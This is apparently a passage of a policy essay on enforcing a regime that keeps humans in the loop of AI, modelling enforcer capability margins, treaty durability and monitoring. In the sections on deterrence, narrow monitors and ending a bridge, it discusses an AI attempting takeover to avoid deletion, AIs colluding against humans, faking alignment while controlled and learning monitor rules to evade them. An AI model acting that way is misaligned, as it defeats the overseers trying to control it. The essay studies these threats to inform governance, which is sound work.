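Current political proposals are far more modest than a regime to police pure AI. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that senior executives signed it. The statement had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

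Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, has since gone further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, set out three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined American legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the company used it only internally.

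The part closest to a hybrid law concerns AI that builds better AI. Amodei opposes letting models create their successors without human intervention or understanding, which would be pure AI in an especially important industry. To prevent this, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies can use a much more capable model to improve the next one. But the waiting period would restrict hybrids as well as pure AI, since a researcher couldn't use the new model for this work either. After it ended, the rule wouldn't require a person to take part.

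Neither plan covers the owner of an existing model who dismisses the people working with it, such as a shipping firm that takes its manager out of every decision. Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he isn't trying to hold pure AI below some level permanently. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland wants a longer wait and an international agreement, because making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China.

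Embedded evaluators would give a hybrid regulator some of the access it needs, but not the power. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Access can also be limited. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, saying this protected information that could speed up competitors, though METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. International inspectors would find access harder to get, since each government would want to see its rivals' evidence and hide its own.

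In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026), Leicht complains that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work, and urges people to develop enforcement mechanisms before politicians choose a flawed one. Pacing is a much simpler rule than a ban on running AI without people.

### One country outside the agreement

Even excellent monitoring would fail if it covered only some countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

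Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down. Countries could face the same choice over hybrids. A country that let firms run pure AI would attract business from every country that made them keep people, and the more countries joined the ban, the more a country would gain by staying out. A firm that wanted to run pure AI could openly register there.

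Such a haven could also sell to the members. Customs officers couldn't tell a contract or piece of software made by pure AI from one made by a hybrid. Members would have to ban all digital services from the haven or inspect the firms that supplied them.

The coalition's best means of pressure is the supply of chips. The MIRI draft has a presumption against selling AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries that don't sign, while members can trade chips and use them under supervision. If this worked, the hardware in a haven outside the coalition would wear out or become obsolete within a few years. Countries outside could still rent members' chips over the internet, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could forbid that too. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei is backing three American bills on chips. But a shortage of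 chips wouldn't stop a country that could make its own. Epoch AI reports that Huawei already runs a data centre in Inner Mongolia on its own chips, with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. The coalition would therefore have to include China.

Membership doesn't guarantee compliance either. In the MIRI draft, a council whose only initial members are the United States and China must approve surprise inspections of suspected sites by consensus, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own data centres. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country gather intelligence on the other.

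For a hybrid regime, the worst case is a major power that signs, makes its civilian firms comply and runs pure AI in its military. Scher and colleagues already allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, because governments wouldn't accept the treaty otherwise. Those are also the sites where a state would gain most by using AI without humans. If the other members found out, they could impose sanctions and then disrupt the project by other means, but only if they were strong enough.

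## How much stronger than defectors must hybrid enforcers be?

The capability margin is how far the enforcers' usable power must exceed a defector's for enforcement to succeed. It matters when a defector can resist, for example by hacking the police, copying its AI to other countries, threatening to release a virus or sheltering behind an army. If a firm's machines are all in one known building, officers can cut the electricity, so the margin hardly matters.

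The margin depends partly on how much computing power each side can use in the conflict, which for the police excludes chips that run hospitals or banks. It also depends on how much each side gets out of a chip, since a hybrid's AI spends time waiting for a person, and on how long the defector grows before anyone finds it. Police delays before a raid give the defector more time to grow, and delays during the conflict let it act unopposed. Attacking may also take fewer resources than defending.

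### A condition for winning

A rough condition for the police to win is

*P* × *f* > *C* × *G* × *A*

Here *P* is the police's computing power and *f* is how much they get out of it compared with pure AI. *C* is the computing power the defector starts with, *G* is how much the defector grows relative to the police while hidden, and *A* is the attacker's advantage, or how many times more power it takes to stop an attack than to carry one out.

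Suppose hybrids are one-sixth as efficient as pure AI, as in the earlier project example. Suppose also that the defector hides for a year, grows sixfold relative to the police in that time and has a tenfold attacker's advantage. The police then need more than 6 × 10 × 6 = 360 times the defector's starting computing power. If they find the defector after three months, it has grown only by a factor of 6<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 1.6, and the requirement falls to about 94 times. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

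| Input | Starting value | Better for the police | Margin needed | Worse for the police | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time hidden | 1 year | 3 months | 94 | 2 years | 2,160 |
| Relative growth per year | Sixfold | None | 60 | Twelvefold | 720 |
| Hybrid efficiency | 1/6 | Equal to pure AI | 60 | 1/60 | 3,600 |
| Attacker's advantage | 10 | 1 | 36 | 1,000 | 36,000 |

The attacker's advantage matters most in this table because its plausible range is so wide. Time matters more the longer a defector stays hidden. Doubling the attacker's advantage always doubles the margin. Doubling the time hidden from one year to two multiplies the margin by six, but doubling a time shorter than about five months multiplies it by less than two. Even with instant detection, the margin would be 60.

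The police can achieve a 360-fold margin against a small defector. If a hidden site starts with the equivalent of 1,000 H100 chips, the police need the equivalent of 360,000, which is less than a fifth of what Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Against a state that has hidden 100,000, they would need 36 million. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, though some are more powerful than an H100. No police force could reach this margin against a country that openly held a tenth of the world's chips, because everyone else together would have only nine times as many.

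These figures are illustrations, and real power isn't simply proportional to resources. Doubling the number of chips may not double what an AI can do, and an army or control of the electricity grid could be worth more than any number of chips. Quality might also matter more than quantity. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that even a network of AGIs a hundred times more intelligent than humanity might lose to one more sophisticated AGI.

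Hybrid enforcers strong enough to defeat a defector may not be strong enough to deter it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI that expects to be deleted might attempt a takeover even with a low chance of success, because it would otherwise face certain defeat. It might also overestimate its chances. Enforcers should therefore expect attacks from weak AIs, which would be easier to defeat but could still do damage.

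### Growth and leads

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin pointed out that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same. *G* would then stay at 1, so the police would need the same margin no matter how late they found a defector.

He argued that a small lead widens if growth is faster than exponential. Suppose each side's growth rate is proportional to its size. The leader starts at size 2, initially growing at 200% a year, and the follower starts at size 1, initially growing at 100%. The lead increases from 2:1 to 3:1 after three months and to 6:1 after just under five months.

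This would help the police if they were ahead in whatever drives the growth. If growth depended on the number of chips, a well-equipped force could still stop defectors it found late. If it depended on the speed of research, hybrids might be behind despite having many more chips, because their research still has to wait for people.

Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that increases available computing power a hundredfold. If a defector made that discovery, the required margin would rise from 360 to 36,000. If the police made it first, they would gain the same advantage until someone copied it, so they need a lead in research as well as in chips. A treaty banning research into better AI would make a leap by a defector less likely, but it would also stop the police from making the discovery first.

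### Is attack easier than defence?

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines the offence-defence balance as how much each side must invest, relative to the other, to win, which is close to what *A* measures. But *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can also mean the amount of damage, a country's vulnerability to coercion, or difficulty, so no published figure can be used in the formula directly.

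The highest recent estimate is for attackers who hide new flaws in what look like helpful software fixes. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research that found these attacks about a thousand times cheaper than defending against them, and automated defences detected only around 62% of attempts. If that ratio held for every kind of attack, the police would need a margin of 36,000. It probably doesn't, because this attack exploits an unusually expensive part of defence, the careful review of each change by a person.

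*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found a much smaller gap when AI agents attacked and defended in live hacking contests. When a defence counted as successful only if it kept the service running, attackers had no statistically significant advantage. That doesn't prove the two sides were equal. The format also helped defenders, because attacks with several stages didn't reliably finish within the 15 minutes allowed, and a defector that had hidden for months would have more time.

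The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It says AI has sped up and scaled up existing kinds of attack but has not, so far, created many new ones. It also describes a disadvantage for defenders of critical systems that would apply to the police. Defenders need reliable tools but have no standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, while attackers can use whatever works and try again when it fails.

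In cybersecurity, more investment by both attackers and defenders may eventually favour the defenders, according to a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe discussed in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. Buterin argues that if everyone has an AI that finds every bug, developers will run it before releasing their software, and attackers will have nothing to exploit. But the police can't count on this advantage while hospitals, utilities and small firms run old software that nobody has checked.

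Biology looks worse for defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have a significant advantage because a pathogen copies itself while researchers are still working on a cure. Buterin thinks either side could make a sudden advance. Filtering or sterilising indoor air might halve the spread of a virus that each patient would otherwise pass to 18 people, but an attacker might design a pathogen that detectors tuned to known viruses would miss.

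In the same interview, Wiblin suggested that conflicts between machines might favour defence or neither side, because the defender can patch any weakness an AI finds. People are harder to patch, which is a particular problem for hybrid police because every hybrid includes a human body. A defector that can't break into the officers' computers could try to infect, threaten or deceive the officers themselves.

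### Speed

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of "flash attacks", in which AI compromises a system before human defenders can respond. In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into outside companies' computers, which suggests that speed and numbers could matter a lot to hybrid enforcers.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of at least one breach is especially sensitive to the relative speed of attack and defence. As a simplified example, suppose an attacker has to get past a series of defences and races the police at each one, with each side's chance of finishing first proportional to its speed. If they are equally fast, ten defences let through one attack in 1,024. If the attacker is six times faster, ten defences let through 21%, and the police need 45 in total to get back to one in 1,024. By contrast, if the two sides are equally fast but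 there are a thousand times as many attacks, ten more defences are enough to offset the increase.

According to the same paper, slow defenders can slow the attacker too. They can require human approval for risky actions, limit how fast data leaves a building and lock accounts after suspicious behaviour. Some attacks are also hard to speed up. An AI that sends a fraudulent email still has to wait for someone to open it, and it can copy files only as fast as the network allows. A world full of hybrids would contain many such delays, which would narrow a pure AI's lead in speed. But most of the defensive measures would also slow lawful hybrids.

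### Police that need pure AI

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that AGIs would eventually become too powerful for humans and narrow AIs (systems built for particular tasks) alone to restrain. They say society would need AGIs that shared human values to restrain the ones that didn't. In a footnote, they mention proposals for people to keep up through technology, as hybrid police would have to do.

Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AIs, set up with human help, that would restrain any AI trying to seize power. He models it on human society, where weaker individuals band together against a would-be tyrant. He thinks it may be the best defence against selfish AIs but concedes that it fails if one AI is stronger than the rest combined.

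That requirement is stricter if attackers have an advantage. If the advantage is tenfold, the loyal members must be more than ten times as strong as the rebels, so rebels must hold less than one-eleventh of the group's total power. A group of twelve equally strong AIs could restrain one rebel among them, but not two.

Hendrycks also concedes that the AIs might collude against humans. To prevent this, the AIs would have to depend on people, as algae depend on the coral they live in for shelter. But people have little to offer advanced AIs. Developers could design the AIs to need human wellbeing in order to function, though Hendrycks expects the AIs to eventually evolve a way around this restriction.

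If the members of this Leviathan were pure AI, the police enforcing a law to protect hybrids would themselves be illegal under it. The enforcers' dilemma is that hybrid police may be too slow to stop pure AI, but they would break the rule they enforce if they unbundled their own AI. Unbundling would cut the required margin from 360 to 60, so a losing force would have a strong reason to do it.

It might also happen gradually. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe missile-defence systems whose human operators have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Police officers in that position would still sign every order but would probably have little influence on what the AI did.

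### More officers

Hybrid police could try to make up for their slowness with numbers. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no more capable than people could still defeat humanity by outnumbering it and controlling more resources. By the same logic, greater numbers and resources could help a large police force against a small defector.

But the AIs in that argument gain numbers by copying themselves, while hybrids also need human officers, who can't be copied. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could run 125 copies of a model, so a margin of 360 would require the police to run 45,000. Assigning an officer to each copy around the clock would take about 190,000 people working 40-hour weeks. If each officer supervised 20 copies, fewer than 10,000 officers would be enough, but each copy would get only three minutes of attention an hour.

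Extra officers also can't speed up a single decision. If one officer needs 30 seconds to understand an attack, 10,000 officers watching it still need 30 seconds. More officers would help most with slow work, such as searching for hidden sites and investigating suspicious firms.

Uploaded officers could be copied and run faster, which would solve both problems. But Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a small group of uploads running much faster than everyone else could become tremendously powerful and would have to be extremely trustworthy.

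### A licensed exception

The law could allow the police to use some pure AI, much as many countries let the police carry weapons that other people can't. Suppose a tenth of the police's computing power ran pure AI at full efficiency and the rest ran hybrids at one-sixth efficiency. Average efficiency would rise from 17% to 25%, and the required margin would fall from 360 to 240.

The licensed AI would then have 24 times the defector's starting computing power, or four times what the defector had after growing sixfold, so the regime would have created a pure AI much larger than the one it feared. If that AI turned against the police, or someone stole it, the hybrids in the force would have the other 216 units of computing power, equivalent to 36 units of pure AI because hybrids are less efficient. They could beat the AI's 24 units in an even contest, but not if the AI had a tenfold attacker's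 advantage.

Splitting the licensed AI among several governments would reduce this danger if the parts didn't cooperate against people. Another safeguard, which Sotala and Yampolskiy attribute to Stuart Armstrong, is a chain of AIs in which each checks one slightly more capable than itself. Humans check the weakest. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that one AI might misjudge the next, or communication along the chain might break down. Someone would also have to build a trustworthy AI for the bottom of the chain, which may be no easier than building a trustworthy superintelligence.

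A more ambitious exception is the "AGI Nanny" proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. This AGI would be somewhat smarter than people and would use surveillance and a large force of robots to stop more advanced AGIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy see promise in the proposal but are unsure it can work. The Nanny's makers would have to specify its goals precisely enough that it stopped other AGIs without harming people, which may be as hard as making a less restricted AGI safe.

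### Narrow monitors under hybrid command

The third possibility is to automate only the fastest part of the work. Officers would decide in advance what should trigger a response, and simple software would carry out the response. A monitor that disconnects a server when a program on it starts copying itself to strangers' computers doesn't decide for itself what to do, so it isn't pure AI. It could act in milliseconds, and an officer could decide later whether to reconnect the server.

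Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, describe a network of automated monitors that reveal information to humans only when an agreed condition is met. ThinThread, a surveillance system at the US National Security Agency, is one precedent. It kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Peterson and colleagues also discuss an "active shield" against future nanotechnology weapons, in which the monitors would watch one another and take immediate physical action against any that malfunctioned. Such a shield would effectively have a monopoly on force, so they want its design to be public and every country to deploy it at the same time.

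Honest mistakes would be manageable. Suppose monitors watched a million lawful systems and wrongly disconnected each one about once every ten years. Officers would have to review about 274 cases a day. At two hours each, that would take about 70 people working full days. Anything irreversible, such as deleting a model, could wait for their decision.

A defector could exploit this wait by raising false alarms. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* describes how language models produce plausible but false security reports in seconds, while experts spend hours or days reviewing them. If a machine triggered a false alarm every ten seconds and each took an officer two hours to investigate, it would keep 720 officers busy. The police could let software dismiss the weakest alarms, but the defector would then try to disguise its real attack as one of them.

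Narrow monitors are therefore best at stopping behaviour that someone has foreseen. They would shorten detection and reaction times, but even if they cut the time a defector stays hidden from a year to a month, the required margin would still be about 70. A capable AI could also study the rules and avoid triggering them.

The monitors would also have to run on computers that a defector couldn't take over. Peterson and colleagues argue that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but using them would mean rebuilding software on which a multi-trillion-dollar industry depends. They suggest growing secure systems alongside the old ones until the new systems can replace them, as personal computers displaced mainframes. They don't expect a major breach to speed this up, because people would see an emergency as the wrong time to experiment and would put even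 more effort into familiar methods that can't work.

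## A temporary bridge or a permanent regime: what past prohibitions show

AI police would have to stay strong enough to stop defectors for as long as the law protected hybrids. Unlike a permanent regime, a bridge regime would end once the world met a stated condition. The argument for permanence is that removing the human would always give an advantage, so pure AI would start to spread again whenever the sanctions stopped.

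Buterin told 80,000 Hours that delaying advanced AI only buys time, because in the end "even a laptop is going to be ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He asked what the time is for, which anyone designing a temporary bridge has to answer. His answer was to develop defensive technology and tools that lead towards merging humans with AI. Supporters of a hybrid regime can't say the time is for merging, because they would already have merged and would still need protection.

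The point about laptops is an even bigger problem for a permanent regime. As training takes less computing power, the police would have to search smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their proposed research ban would slow the trend, but a single invention can undo years of restraint. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

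### Three conditions for ending a bridge

The first possible condition is proof that pure AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts in people's interests. Scher and colleagues would want alignment researchers to have been solving alignment problems for years, and experts to agree that the methods work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored AI project. Meeting this condition would make pure AI safe to release, but pure AI would then take over the hybrids' dominant position. The condition therefore suits people who support hybrids for safety, but not those who want hybrids to stay dominant.

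The second condition is that uploads can compete with pure AI. This is the only one of the three that would let hybrids stay dominant without police. Sotala and Yampolskiy think uploading would be only a short-term solution. Programmers have to make AI software easy to modify, while brains didn't evolve to be modified, so a later AI might improve faster than any upload. The condition could therefore stop being true a few years after the regime ended. Uploads could still help in the meantime, since a team of uploaded researchers running 100 times faster than ordinary people would do a century of work in a year.

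The third condition is that defences are strong enough for the world to tolerate defectors. Scher and colleagues expect at least one future technology to be too dangerous and too hard to defend against. They also warn that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have AI that can break into essential computer systems before defenders have secured them all. Like the first condition, this one wouldn't protect hybrids' position.

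Two governments could therefore agree to a temporary prohibition and later disagree about what should follow it. The prohibition could also become permanent if nobody ever met the condition for ending it. The campaign group PauseAI accepts that possibility for superintelligence, arguing that people should never train systems they can't make safe.

### Five past prohibitions

History offers some evidence of how long people can refrain from using a technology.

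| Prohibition | Duration | Can others detect cheating? | What a cheat gains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | Usually, because bombs need large plants and rare materials | Deterrence and status | Nine countries have nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | Rarely, because weapons laboratories resemble civilian ones | A weapon that is hard to control | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
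| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | Usually for large stocks, less often for small batches | Little against a well-equipped army | Members destroyed all declared stocks; Syria cheated |
| Heritable genome editing | National rules, many from the 1990s | Rarely before a birth | Little for most parents | One known offender |
| Firearms under Japan's shoguns | 1600s to 1850s | Usually, because gunsmiths were few | A lot in war, little in peace | Restraint ended when foreign warships arrived |

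The nuclear treaty is the most encouraging case. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. Buterin points out that nuclear weapons allowed a "bright line" between what was permitted and what wasn't, so inspections could be intrusive without spreading to everything else. He doubts that AI has such a line. Drawing one would be especially hard for a hybrid law, since the same model would be legal when used with a person and illegal when run alone.

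Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that fear also led governments to accept inspections. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Governments might accept similar inspections to prevent an AI catastrophe, but probably not just to keep people's share of the economy from shrinking.

The treaty has never covered every country. India, Pakistan and Israel didn't sign it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iran may withdraw too. In September 2026, Western governments proposed reporting Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching the treaty, the first such step in 20 years, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). The board of the UN's nuclear agency approved the resolution, and on 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts called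 for a review of whether to leave, Xinhua reported. By 23 November, bills to withdraw were before Iran's parliament, according to the Russian magazine Profile.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a great power can secretly violate a ban when nobody inspects its facilities. The Soviet Union helped to found the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

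Pasechnik's defection supports the idea that people inside a secret project are among the best sources of information about it, but he defected after the Soviet Union had been cheating for about 15 years. In the growth model, a pure AI with a growth advantage of 0.5 a year would grow about 1,800-fold relative to hybrids if it stayed hidden that long. Late discovery of the Soviet weapons did far less damage because stored weapons didn't grow in number on their own.

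Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the convention and the nuclear treaty as the two strongest precedents for a binding AI agreement. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the convention's council can block it only by a three-quarters vote. This is much stricter than the MIRI draft, which requires consensus before inspectors can go in. By 2023 members had destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and surrendered its declared stock, but according to international investigators it later used sarin and chlorine. The convention shows that governments will let inspectors into an ordinary industry, but they were giving up weapons that most armies no longer wanted.

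National laws and professional disapproval restrain heritable genome editing, but there is no worldwide treaty. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no other scientist is known to have followed him. The authorities learned of the births only because He Jiankui wanted recognition and a journalist found his clinical trial records, whereas a firm secretly running standalone AI would want money and avoid attention. Parents also have little reason to break the rules, because embryo screening already lets most of them avoid passing on a serious genetic disease.

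Japan's limits on firearms come closest to a long ban on something that gives a competitive advantage. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country, they licensed gunsmiths and restricted production, and gun technology hardly advanced for two centuries. Historians dispute how strict the limits were, since farmers kept many guns to scare off animals. The restraint depended on peace at home and little contact with rivals abroad. American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords began buying modern weapons, and the shogunate fell in 1868. A hybrid regime would be in a similar position if a country outside it developed standalone AI.

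Modern Japan also bans most private guns and has very few shootings, but in 2022 a man killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a gun he made himself. A ban can succeed when it leaves only a few isolated offenders who can each do limited damage, but one person with a copied AI might do much more.

None of these five prohibitions covered something that every competitor would gain from daily and could copy at almost no cost. Two other bans were somewhat closer. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and their guns, which mattered constantly to rival navies. Finke notes that several members violated its spirit or terms before Japan gave notice to leave, and it expired at the end of 1936. America's national ban on alcohol covered a product that people could make at home and sell at a profit every day. Both bans lasted about 14 years. Two cases don't establish a pattern,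 but they give us reason not to assume that a hybrid regime would last as long as the nuclear treaty.

### How reliable a permanent regime must be

If a regime has the same probability *p* of failing each year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance of failure each year | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
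| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |

A regime with any constant yearly risk of failure will eventually fail. It has a real chance of lasting forever only if that risk keeps falling. If the risk started at 1% a year and halved every 20 years, the regime would have about a 75% chance of never failing. But the risk rises as training gets cheaper. If it started at 0.1% a year and doubled every decade, the regime would have a 64% chance of lasting 50 years and less than a 3% chance of lasting 80.

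Universal compliance also becomes less likely as a regime gains members. Suppose a regime has 190 members, about as many as the nuclear treaty, and each has only a 0.01% chance a year of defecting. Any one member has a 99% chance of complying for a century, but the chance that all of them do is about 15%.

Past arms treaties suggest a failure rate of roughly 3% a year. The nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties have been in force for a combined total of about 136 years. The Washington treaty, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the two START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons add about 73. Counting the START pair as one, each of these treaties suffered a serious breach, lost a member or lapsed, which makes six failures in about 210 years. At that rate, a regime has a 40% chance of lasting 30 years and a 5% chance of lasting a century. The sample is small, and the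 rate depends on which treaties are counted. The world also survived all six failures, whereas a hybrid regime might not recover from one if pure AI escaped and kept growing.

### Who would end a bridge

A temporary prohibition doesn't have to hold for as long as a permanent one, but someone has to decide when it is safe to end it. Finke examined eight international agreements, including the nuclear and biological treaties, and found that none states criteria for ending the agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly say how a dissatisfied member can leave.

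Governments could appoint a council of experts, but they might disagree with its judgment or resent its power. Finke also warns that companies would work hard to meet the condition for lifting the restrictions, regardless of its purpose, while others might try to keep the restrictions in place after AI became safe. For example, if the condition were several years without an AI accident, someone who wanted to prolong the restrictions could cause an accident.

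Even honest experts would make mistakes. Suppose pure AI isn't safe, and a council that reviews it every year has a 2% chance of wrongly approving it each time. Over 20 annual reviews, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 33%. Requiring approval two years in a row would cut this to less than 1% if the mistakes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a council that missed a flaw one year could miss it again the next.

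Finke's solution is to have a new organisation spend the first five years drafting the conditions, which the member states would then have to agree on. If they couldn't, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. An impatient government could therefore end the agreement by blocking both the conditions and the extension. If the restrictions instead continued until everyone agreed to lift them, any member could make them permanent.

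The people enforcing a temporary prohibition might not want it to end. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and committed in principle to disarm, as *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes, while the other members gave up the right to build any. All five still have them 56 years later. If hybrid police were allowed some standalone AI of their own, other countries would have reason to doubt that they would give it up. The same suspicion helped defeat the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States would have kept its atomic bombs until international controls were working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers have drawn the lesson from this plan that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

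Ordinary hybrids would have a similar motive. If ending the regime meant losing their jobs or businesses to pure AI, they could keep asking for another year of tests, and as voters they might get it.

It is hard to guarantee that a treaty will be permanent. Finke points out that under international law, the members of a treaty can end it at any time if they all consent, even if it contains no exit clause. A member might also try to leave by citing a fundamental change of circumstances, such as a country outside the treaty coming close to building more advanced AI.

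The last weak point is that an AI might behave well only while people control it. It could be pretending, or, as Lo and Zhao find, competition could erode even genuine alignment once control ends. Governments could lift the restrictions in stages and watch what happened. They could tighten a limit on training again after a bad result, but it would be much harder to recall an AI that thousands of firms had already copied.

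### The case for a few decades

Despite these problems, a bridge may be useful if people use the time well. The most detailed plan for doing so is AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. Under its recommended course, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, a co-author, describes development taking "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" in Axios' *First look* (2026).

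Under the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would move almost all AI chips into data centres that both could inspect. In the mid-2030s they would stop advancing AI once it was about as capable as the best human experts, confine these AIs to guarded buildings, and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment. Other AIs and people would watch for sabotage. After roughly a decade of this work, and only if everyone was very confident in the result, the AIs would receive final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continued to run ordinary government.

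The plan's designers don't want to wait much longer than that. They expect the agreement to break down eventually, and note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left. They assume that a cheating country could hide 1.5% of its chips, and calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. Cheaper training would also eventually put dangerous AI within reach of a university laboratory.

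A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that releasing pure AI today would have a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and that research halves this risk every ten years. Suppose also that the regime has a constant yearly chance of collapsing, and that collapse always ends in disaster.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Best time to end the bridge | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | After about 7 years | 56% |
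| 1% | After about 20 years | 72% |
| 0.1% | After about 51 years | 94% |

At a 1% yearly chance of collapse, keeping the regime for a century would reduce the chance of a good outcome to 37%, worse than having no regime at all. This result depends heavily on the assumption that an unplanned end would be more dangerous than a planned one. Otherwise, waiting longer would never hurt. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* supports the assumption by arguing that a broken treaty would restart the race to superintelligence in chaotic conditions. It also quotes the plan's advice that people should prefer a longer halt, called Plan S, if they think the agreement is stable and that building more capable AI early wouldn't help much with safety.

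Scher and colleagues are less confident that research will progress on schedule. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that could last for decades. They also doubt that AIs can safely do most of the alignment research, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones may already be dangerous.

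Even a short pause could be valuable if people treated it as an emergency. Buterin's "soft pause" would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a global soft pause button to cut AI* quotes him as saying that a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of less urgent work. That may be optimistic, but urgency does matter, because a 20-year pause that doesn't speed up or improve alignment research mostly postpones the danger. A cut that large would also idle most lawful hybrids, so it could serve only as a brief emergency measure within a longer bridge.

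Plan A would also need changes before it could serve as a bridge for hybrids. It relies on huge numbers of pure AIs to do the research, so a hybrid law would have to allow them inside the guarded data centres while banning them everywhere else. The plan ends with pure AI holding the final say over the most dangerous decisions. Someone concerned only with human survival might accept that, but keeping hybrids dominant would require a different ending.

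## Does the need for AI police cancel the safety case for hybrids?

Neither Plan A nor the MIRI treaty asks anyone to merge with an AI. Both depend on governments strong enough to hold AI back, and a world with such governments might be just as safe without hybrids. Written out as an argument, the objection runs like this:

1. People who wanted safety preferred hybrids because merging seemed to avoid both uncontrolled AI and a world power strong enough to control it.
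2. If pure AI outperforms hybrids, only such a power can keep hybrids dominant.
3. A power that could do this could also ban superhuman AI, or hold it back until researchers had learned to align it.
4. Either course would be at least as safe as policing hybrids.
5. So merging adds risks of its own and saves nothing.

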